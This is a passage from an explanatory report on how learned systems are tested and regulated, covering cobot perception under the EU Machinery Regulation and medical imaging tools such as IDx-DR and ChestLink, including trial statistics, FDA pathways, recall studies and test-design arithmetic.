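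The defect detector did not work well at first because ceiling lights caused reflections and shadows on the hoods. The engineers added and repositioned lights, fitted an anti-glare lens to the camera and trained the detector on new images, after which its accuracy reached about 85%. Most of the remaining errors were false alarms on white hoods, where the detector mistook illuminated button icons for defects. It would therefore be useful to list hood colour in the operating domain and report test results separately for each colour.

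Ünal and colleagues considered 85% acceptable for a pilot because an operator checks every region that the detector flags. This check removes false alarms but does not catch defects that the detector misses. Operators also had fewer chances to notice those defects themselves, since eye tracking showed that they looked at the product 82% less often than before. A missed scratch is only a quality problem, and the cell sensibly tests electrical safety separately with a conventional instrument.

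The time to check each hood fell from 82 to 61 seconds, and the station needed one operator instead of three. Operators reported significantly lower mental demand, but they scored lower on readiness to use new technology with the cobots (2.88) than in manual work (3.18), and some were wary of leaving quality decisions to the AI. These results don't show how often or how hard the arm touched anyone.

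### General-purpose robot models

Robotic foundation models are meant to handle many tasks, unlike Silverline's two models, which each do one narrow job. Developers train them on varied data so that a factory can adapt one to a new task or robot with little engineering, perhaps by giving it an instruction in ordinary language. This would be most useful in factories that make many products in small numbers, where programming a robot for each product is expensive.

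In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) assessed how ready robotic foundation models are for industry. They drew up 149 criteria from the literature on industrial robots, covering needs such as safety, fast response, robust perception and affordable integration. They applied every criterion to 324 models that can handle objects, which required 48,276 decisions. They used a language model to help with these decisions and checked its judgements against those of experts.

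Even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria. Most were strong in one or two areas and weak in the rest. Kube and colleagues conclude that progress towards industrial use depends more on combining safety, speed and perception in systems that others can audit than on better benchmark results. Publications rose sharply in 2025, so individual ratings will soon be out of date.

A factory can still use such a model in one restricted cell despite its low score. A conventional controller can limit the robot's force and speed, as with any other cobot, and engineers can test the model on the parts the cell handles. But the flexibility that makes the model attractive also makes it harder to test. If staff can give the robot a new task by typing a sentence, each new sentence may take it outside the tested domain. Retraining the model for a new product would also require new tests.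 The factory would have to restrict staff to a list of tested instructions or make sure the controller's limits keep every possible movement safe.

### What the EU requires from 2027

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It requires its strictest assessment procedures for safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and for such systems when they are built into a machine. A notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved, must take part in the assessment.

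This applies only to learned systems that perform a safety function, not to a vision system that just locates parts. Manufacturers therefore have another reason to leave safety to conventional controllers.

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company, asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning in use, or also those that stopped learning after development. Most machine-learning systems are of the second kind, so the answer affects most of them. A detector with fixed parameters might fall outside the strictest group. It would still be on a second list, as a protective device for detecting people. Manufacturers can assess their own products on that list if they follow suitable harmonised standards, but this option is of little use while there are no detailed standards for learned detectors.

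Locherer and colleagues describe three ways for a notified body to assess a learned safety component. It can examine a sample of the product and its documentation, leaving the manufacturer to check its own production. It can assess the manufacturer's quality management system. Or it can examine an individual unit, which could suit a custom-built cobot cell. They also warn that there may be too few notified bodies with the right expertise, and say these bodies accept no concrete, systematic method of assessing learned components. A manufacturer may therefore be legally required to get an assessment before anyone has agreed on what evidence is enough.

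Some of the Regulation's technical requirements resemble restricted deployment. The control system of a self-evolving machine must not let it act outside its defined task and movement space. It must be possible to correct the machine at any time. Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions, and manufacturers must keep them for a year. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. The European Union also expects the risk assessment to cover changes in behaviour that the manufacturer intends to happen after the sale. The Regulation sets no maximum miss rate, so engineers still have to derive one from the risk assessment and the relevant standards.

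In July 2026 the European Union exempted machinery from the direct application of most of the AI Act, to avoid overlap with the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must now add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For about a year and a half, manufacturers may therefore need an outside assessment under the Machinery Regulation while its specific AI requirements do not yet apply. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that, until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

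It is hard to find a learned safety sensor for cobots that has passed certification. Kurzidem and colleagues named none in April 2026, and wrote that technical and legal problems still kept AI out of safety-critical settings. *General Principles for Assessing the Safety of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), from the German accident insurers' association DGUV, was stricter. It recommended conventional technology wherever that could do the job, and said that AI assistance systems could not count as safety functions. The insurers expected to revise the preference for conventional technology as AI improved. A buyer offered a "certified" AI sensor should ask whether the certificate covers the learned detection itself or only the hardware around it, and for which operating domain.

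### What safety costs in output

Kurzidem and colleagues give no figures for how much barriers and slow speeds reduce production, but the distance formula allows an estimate. Suppose a cobot takes ten seconds per part at 1 m/s, six for moving and four for gripping and releasing. The table shows the effect of slowing it down, assuming it brakes equally hard at every speed. The third column adds the 0.9 seconds for nine camera frames.

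| Robot speed | Protective distance | Distance with nine-frame detection | Parts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1.19 m | 3.53 m | 360 |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.79 m | 2.68 m | 225 |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.61 m | 2.28 m | 129 |

Halving the robot's speed reduces the clearance needed around it by 40 centimetres but cuts output by more than a third. When detection takes nine frames, slowing the robot helps even less, because most of the clearance is for the distance a person walks during those frames.

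It is usually better to run the cobot at full speed and stop it when someone comes too close. In this example, it produces more that way than at a constant 0.5 m/s if it is stopped less than 37.5% of the time. In a cell where people work right beside the arm all day, it will be stopped for longer than that, so a slow robot that is allowed to touch people makes more sense.

The larger distance can also cancel the advantage of learned detection. Suppose people are within 1.19 metres of the arm 5% of the time and within 3.53 metres 30% of the time, while AGVs pass close by for another 10%. A conventional sensor that stops for both people and AGVs leaves the arm running 85% of the time, or 306 parts an hour. A learned detector that ignores AGVs but needs nine frames, and therefore the 3.53-metre distance, leaves it running 70% of the time, or 252 parts an hour. A faster detector could reverse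 this result, so a factory should estimate how often people are within each distance before it pays for one.

Speed limits barely slow production when the arm isn't the bottleneck. At Silverline, the cobot kept to the speed limits for collaborative work, and checking a hood still took a quarter less time than before. Where the arm's speed does matter, a factory could keep a conventional sensor for the safety stop and use a learned detector only to slow or redirect the arm before anyone gets close enough to trigger the stop. If the detector misses someone, the conventional sensor still stops the arm, and the factory loses only a few seconds of production.

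## Medical imaging tools

A conventional controller can keep a cobot safe, but it can't catch a disease that an imaging tool has missed. If no doctor checks the images, safety depends on how the tool's use is limited and how well it performs in tests within those limits.

The FDA accepted such an arrangement in April 2018, when it authorised IDx-DR (now sold as LumineticsCore), the first autonomous diagnostic AI it had authorised in any field of medicine. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the eyes of a patient with diabetes. The software checks the images for diabetic retinopathy and decides whether the patient should see a specialist.

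### The limits on IDx-DR

Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's summary of its decision on the software of that name. Clinics may use the software for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and the labelling also restricts it to patients without visual symptoms. The trial behind the decision set the minimum age at 22. The software needs two colour photographs of each eye, which must come from one camera model, the Topcon NW400. One photograph is centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision.

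The task is equally narrow. The software reports only whether it has detected "more than mild" retinopathy, a category that includes macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, doctors should refer patients who test positive and retest those who test negative in 12 months.

Software enforces the limits on image quality by checking focus, colour, exposure and field of view within seconds, so the operator can retake a poor photograph while the patient is still in the chair. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the pupils with eye drops and tries up to three more times. If there is still no result, the FDA warns clinics to retest the patient or refer them to a specialist. The limits on which patients can be tested are weaker, because the software can't determine from four photographs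 whether someone already has a diagnosis.

The FDA also set rules for later devices of this type. Developers must analyse the hazards, test under the expected conditions of use and measure how results vary with the operator and the camera. They can't treat several images of one patient as independent without a good reason. For IDx-DR, three operators used two cameras to photograph 24 people ten times each. The software gave the same result on every usable set of photographs for 23 of them, and a different result on one set for the other person.

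### The trial in primary care

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR at 10 US primary care sites. IDx funded the trial and some of the researchers were affiliated with the company, so the design had to keep the company away from the results. Before the trial began, an outside firm locked the software, including its preset threshold. Until the data were final, the firm held the system, images and results in escrow and did all the maintenance. The researchers ran no interim analyses.

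The operators were ordinary clinic staff who had never photographed an eye before their four hours of training. The trial therefore measured how well the software worked on photographs taken by such staff.

The reference standard came from the Fundus Photograph Reading Center in Wisconsin, which has long graded images for eye-disease trials. On the same visit, a certified photographer used a different camera to take stereo photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina as the images IDx-DR received, plus a scan that shows the retina in cross-section. Three experts graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's output. With the wider photographs and the scan, the reading center could find disease that was invisible in IDx-DR's images.

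Of the 900 people who enrolled, 892 completed the procedures and 819 had both an expert grade and a software result. The reading centre found more than mild retinopathy in 198 of the 819, and the software had flagged 173 of those. After a planned statistical adjustment, Abràmoff and colleagues report a sensitivity of 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and a specificity of 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). The adjustment matters mainly for specificity, because partway through the trial the researchers began recruiting people with high blood sugar to find enough cases. The software gave a usable result for 96.1% of the people the reading centre could grade.

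Most of the disease the software missed was less urgent. Photographs alone showed 38 people whose sight was in danger, and the software caught 37 of them. Adding cross-sectional scans raised the total to 51, of whom the software caught 47.

### The hypothesis behind the 85% goal

Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded a pre-specified sensitivity goal of 85%. The estimated sensitivity did, but the lower end of its interval is 81.8%, so the trial doesn't rule out a true sensitivity below 85%. A system with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would catch at least 173 out of 198 cases about one time in five.

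The hypothesis the researchers actually tested was weaker. If $p$ is the sensitivity, they set out to reject

$$H_0: p < 75\%$$

with a 2.5% chance of doing so wrongly, and the lower end of the interval is comfortably above 75%. The corresponding figure for specificity was 77.5%. The 85% was the alternative hypothesis, a value they chose with the expected enrolment and the regulator's requirements in mind. A safety case should therefore claim that the system finds at least about 82% of cases. For an estimate of 87.2% to exclude 85%, the trial would have needed nearly 900 people with the disease.

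### Patients outside the main result

The main analysis left out 73 of the people who had completed the procedures. Forty had no grade from the reading centre, and the software had rejected the photographs of the other 33. Abràmoff and colleagues ran a worst-case analysis that assumed the software was wrong about all 40 ungraded people. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, but its lower confidence limit of 76.7% was still above the 75% that the software had to exceed in the trial.

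Ten of the 33 people with rejected photographs had the disease. Whether they count as failures depends on what the clinic does next. If it refers all of them, 183 of 208 people with the disease reach a specialist. If it sends them home, only 173 do. (The FDA's summary counts 38 rejected and 35 ungraded people, but gives the same ten cases of disease.)

| Way of counting | Share of diseased people found |
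|---|---|
| Almost identical system on laboratory images | 97% |
| Trial, if the clinic refers everyone with rejected photographs | 88.0% |
| Trial, main result | 87.2% |
| Trial, if the clinic sends everyone with rejected photographs home | 83.2% |
| Trial, worst case for the ungraded people | 80.7% |

The drop from 97% in the laboratory means that misses rose from 3 to about 13 in every 100 cases. Abràmoff and colleagues give three likely reasons. In the laboratory study, experts had set the correct answers from the same photographs the software saw, so disease that was invisible in them could not count as a miss. Novices took the photographs in the trial. The trial also enrolled patients as they came, which left less room for selecting easy cases. The first reason suggests that the laboratory study overestimated the software's sensitivity, which would explain part of the drop. Most test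 sets for eye-imaging tools have the same weakness, so the sensitivities measured on them are probably too high as well.

### Glaucoma and other diseases

IDx did not design the software to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve that can also cause blindness. In the trial, the software flagged five of the 11 people who had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about a third of the other six, or roughly two people, had some form of the disease. The software also did not flag another 13 people with possible signs of macular degeneration. These numbers are too small to give a reliable rate.

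The FDA's warnings say that IDx-DR doesn't screen for glaucoma and that patients should see an eye specialist for that. But a patient who hears that the eye test was clear may well skip the appointment, and someone who gives up a yearly visit to a specialist could be worse off. However, fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend, and a test for one disease is better than none for someone who would otherwise see nobody.

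### Why the FDA accepted the remaining misses

At the trial's accuracy, a clinic that screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, would find 87 of them, miss 13 and refer 84 healthy people, so about half of its referrals would be unnecessary. The FDA considered unnecessary referrals a small harm, since a yearly specialist examination is the recommended care anyway.

It accepted the misses largely because retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later test can still detect it. If the errors were independent from year to year, two tests would both miss only 1.6% of cases. They probably aren't independent, because a small lesion that is hard to detect one year can be hard to detect the next. But lesions also become easier to detect as they grow. This argument wouldn't apply to a tool for strokes or collapsed lungs.

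IDx-DR's maker also accepts contractual liability for diagnostic errors, according to Hanhart, Celi and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. They call this exceptional because most AI suppliers leave the responsibility with the doctor. Accepting liability gives the company a reason to enforce the limits on the device's use, but it is not evidence of accuracy.

### Results in ordinary clinics

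Later results depend heavily on which patients the researchers included and how they defined disease. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* reports 94.4% sensitivity and 90.5% specificity for severe retinopathy, measured against an ophthalmologist's examination. These figures exclude patients whose photographs were missing or unusable, and both fell when the researchers included those patients.

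*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a test of IDx-DR on patients from the Hoorn Diabetes Care System in the Netherlands. Three retinal specialists set the reference grades under two grading scales. IDx-DR found 91% of the cases that needed referral under one scale and 68% under the other. A clinic relying on a published sensitivity therefore has to check that the study used the same referral threshold as the clinic.

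Image quality also varies much more than in the trial. Hanhart and colleagues report that 12% to 43% of images are ungradable when taken without pupil-widening eye drops, compared with 3.4% with them. The trial's 4% came after as many as six attempts, and nearly a quarter of patients needed drops, so a clinic that skips these steps shouldn't expect the same result.

A tool can seem to avoid the problem by accepting nearly every image. At an Indian health centre described in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, human graders found 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, while the software rejected only four. It detected 78.9% of referable retinopathy but only 26.5% of macular oedema. Its acceptance rate of over 99% is higher than IDx-DR's 96%, but it includes photographs that the human graders couldn't read.

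Average accuracy across many retinopathy tools is good. *From validation to public health impact* cites a synthesis of 34 real-world studies in which pooled sensitivity was 94% and specificity was 89%. These figures, too, cover only gradable images.

### The usual route to the market

Very few imaging tools go through a trial like this one. IDx-DR was a new kind of device, so it used the FDA's De Novo pathway, in which the developer has to show directly that the device is safe and effective. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) found that 96.2% of AI devices had instead taken the 510(k) pathway, in which the developer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

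The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). This is only an approximate count of products. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, which hosts the list, explains that the agency finds devices mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, so it misses some. A new version of an old device can also get its own entry.

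Radiology accounted for 1,094 (76.5%) of the 1,430 AI devices the FDA had authorised by the end of 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Radiology's share of new devices fell from 85.5% in 2020–2022 to 77.5% in 2023–2025.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public records of 903 devices. Of these, 505 (55.9%) had a reported clinical performance study, 218 were recorded as having none, and the records for the rest had no information either way. Only 41 of the 505 studies were described as prospective, meaning that the researchers planned the test before enrolling patients, and another 12 as randomised. Together, these account for about 6% of all the devices. The study design was missing from about half of the 505 records, so the true share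 may be higher.

Published trials are rarer still. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered trials linked from the FDA's summaries and found them for 34 devices, including 3 of the 1,059 in radiology. Twelve of the trials had led to a peer-reviewed publication, and three measured outcomes such as deaths or serious illness. This method can miss trials that other researchers ran later, such as Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening, so three is probably too low.

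According to the FDA's page, the public summaries leave out most of what an application may contain, so a device may have been tested even if its summary mentions no study. But a hospital can't use evidence it has no access to. To decide whether a test result applies to its own patients, equipment and operators, it needs to know which ones the test covered.

A retrospective study on stored images can still be good evidence if the images are a random sample from the intended use. But it usually can't measure how well new operators take the images, or what happens to patients who never get a usable one. Both affected the result in the IDx-DR trial.

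### What recalls can tell

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices with the FDA's recall records. Manufacturers recalled 60 of them (6.3%), in 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the events. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times higher for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

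A later study supports the association but makes it look less certain. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had collected. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjusting for other differences between the devices, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical radiology device combining software and hardware had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and a 3.7% chance with one. The intervals around the estimates overlap almost completely.

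Whether a device included hardware made a bigger difference to its recall rate. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. Some of the recalls may therefore have had little to do with a learned model.

Ren and colleagues also found that the most common kind of problem among recalled devices was a problem with use, where people didn't use a device as its manufacturer expected. Such problems appeared in the records of 31 devices, 12 of which manufacturers had recalled. Restricting a device to an intended use protects patients only if its operators keep to that use.

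A low recall rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because somebody has to notice a fault before a manufacturer can recall a device. If a fracture tool misses 15% of fractures at one hospital and 5% elsewhere, the first hospital will find out only if it checks. Untested devices may therefore have faults that never lead to a recall, and those devices would look unproblematic in the studies above.

### Chest X-rays without a radiologist

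Some tools can report normal chest X-rays on their own and leave all the others to a radiologist. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification for this in 2022.

A tool that clears normal chest X-rays has a simpler output than IDx-DR, but a normal result has to cover much more. A negative result from IDx-DR means that the software found no more than mild retinopathy, whereas a normal chest X-ray report means that there is no sign of anything important, including diseases the developers never thought to list. Testers can't cover all of these by checking one disease at a time, so they have to take a random sample of the X-rays the tool has cleared and ask experts to look for any abnormality.

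The British test by Storey and colleagues gives an idea of the risk, although their tool only sorted X-rays in the background. It cleared about a fifth of them and made one significant miss for every 400 it cleared. With 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as one in 300. If the hospitals had sent out the tool's results as final reports, those reports would have omitted 31 findings that the radiologists' reports contained.

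If a radiologist needs one minute to read a normal X-ray, not reading the 12,422 X-rays that the tool cleared would save 207 hours, or about $41,000 at $200 an hour. That is roughly $1,300 saved for each significant finding lost, which seems too little if many of the findings are early cancers. Using the tool could be more worthwhile where X-rays wait for weeks because there are too few radiologists, since delays also harm patients.

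Reviewing only the cases where the tool and the radiologist disagree is less of a weakness here than in other tests, because if both miss a tumour, removing the radiologist changes nothing for that patient. But the review supports only the claim that the tool is about as safe as current practice. To find out how safe either is, experts would also have to read the cases where the two agree.

A hospital could make the tool stricter, so that it clears fewer X-rays and misses less. To claim fewer than one significant miss per 1,000 cleared X-rays, the hospital would need 2,995 cleared X-rays with no significant misses. At the British clearance rate, it would have to collect about 15,000 X-rays to get that many, and more at a stricter setting. The hospital could also restrict the tool to a narrower domain, such as outpatients with no history of cancer.

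### General-purpose imaging models

An imaging foundation model learns from a broad collection of images, and developers then adapt it to many tasks. The FDA has begun to clear tools of this kind, and IntuitionLabs lists Aidoc's CARE among the landmark clearances. Diagnostic Imaging's September 2026 *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* included chest X-ray software based on a foundation model.

Tools that write text are at an earlier stage. None of the 1,016 authorisations reviewed in *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (2025) involved a large language model. *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, June 2026) reported that Aidoc's First Read, which drafts chest X-ray reports, had received breakthrough designation. This status gives a developer closer contact with the FDA during review but doesn't allow it to sell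 the device.

In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on regulating medical devices that use generative AI. The agency asked for comments on how to evaluate these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards, so developers do not yet have a settled procedure to follow.

When a foundation model is part of a tool with one fixed output, such as a warning of a broken rib, testers can treat it like any other black box. They can measure its failure rate on a random sample regardless of how the model learned. Testing becomes harder when the tool has many outputs.

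### Testing a tool with many findings

Suppose a chest X-ray tool reports 20 findings. To measure the sensitivity for each as precisely as in the IDx-DR trial, testers need about 198 cases of each, or 3,960 in total if every case shows only one. If a finding appears in one X-ray in 500, a random sample would need about 99,000 X-rays to include that many cases, so testers will have to search for cases of rare findings.

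False alarms also accumulate across findings. If a supplier advertises a tool that checks for 20 findings with 95% specificity for each, and the tool's errors are independent, 64% of healthy patients will get at least one false alarm. That makes the tool close to useless for screening healthy people. Keeping the share at 5% would require a specificity of about 99.7% for each finding. The hospital should therefore ask the supplier how many healthy patients get no false alarms at all.

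Findings can also interact, so a model may miss one abnormality when another is present. Twenty findings make 190 possible pairs, which is too many to test fully, so experts have to choose the pairs that occur together in practice or would be dangerous to overlook. It also makes sense to require a separate result for a collapsed lung but to pool minor findings such as old rib fractures.

### Testing free text

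A written report has no single right version, so testers first have to define a failure. One workable definition is an error that could change the patient's treatment, such as a missed tumour, an invented fracture, a finding on the wrong side or a confident statement about something the image leaves uncertain. Each report then either passes or fails. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one report in 100 contains such an error, testers need 299 random reports without one. They should count reports instead of sentences, because the errors within a report are often related.

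Experts will disagree about which errors are significant. Testers can reduce bias in these judgments by mixing the tool's reports with radiologists' reports and hiding the source of each. This also shows how often radiologists make such errors, which a hospital needs to know to judge whether a rate of one in 100 is good or bad. At the earlier price of $69 for three readings of a report, marking 299 reports from the tool and 299 from radiologists costs about $41,000.

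Another language model could do the marking for much less money, but the result would then depend on a second learned component, and testers would have to check its marks against experts' marks.

If the tool only drafts reports for a radiologist to sign, testing should assess the signed version. Automation bias will probably lead the radiologist to miss some errors in the draft, so testers should plant known errors and measure how many remain in the signed version.

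Restricting the output of a tool that writes imaging reports avoids much of the work of testing it. A developer can have the model choose from a fixed list of findings, locations and degrees of severity, and use conventional software to turn those choices into sentences. The report will read less naturally and can't describe anything unusual, but testers can score every choice as right or wrong. Cases that don't fit the list go to a radiologist, provided the tool can recognise them.

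Updates are harder to manage when many functions share one model. If the developer retrains the model to find rib fractures more reliably, its results for tumours may also change. The hospital should then rerun its stored test images for all 20 findings.
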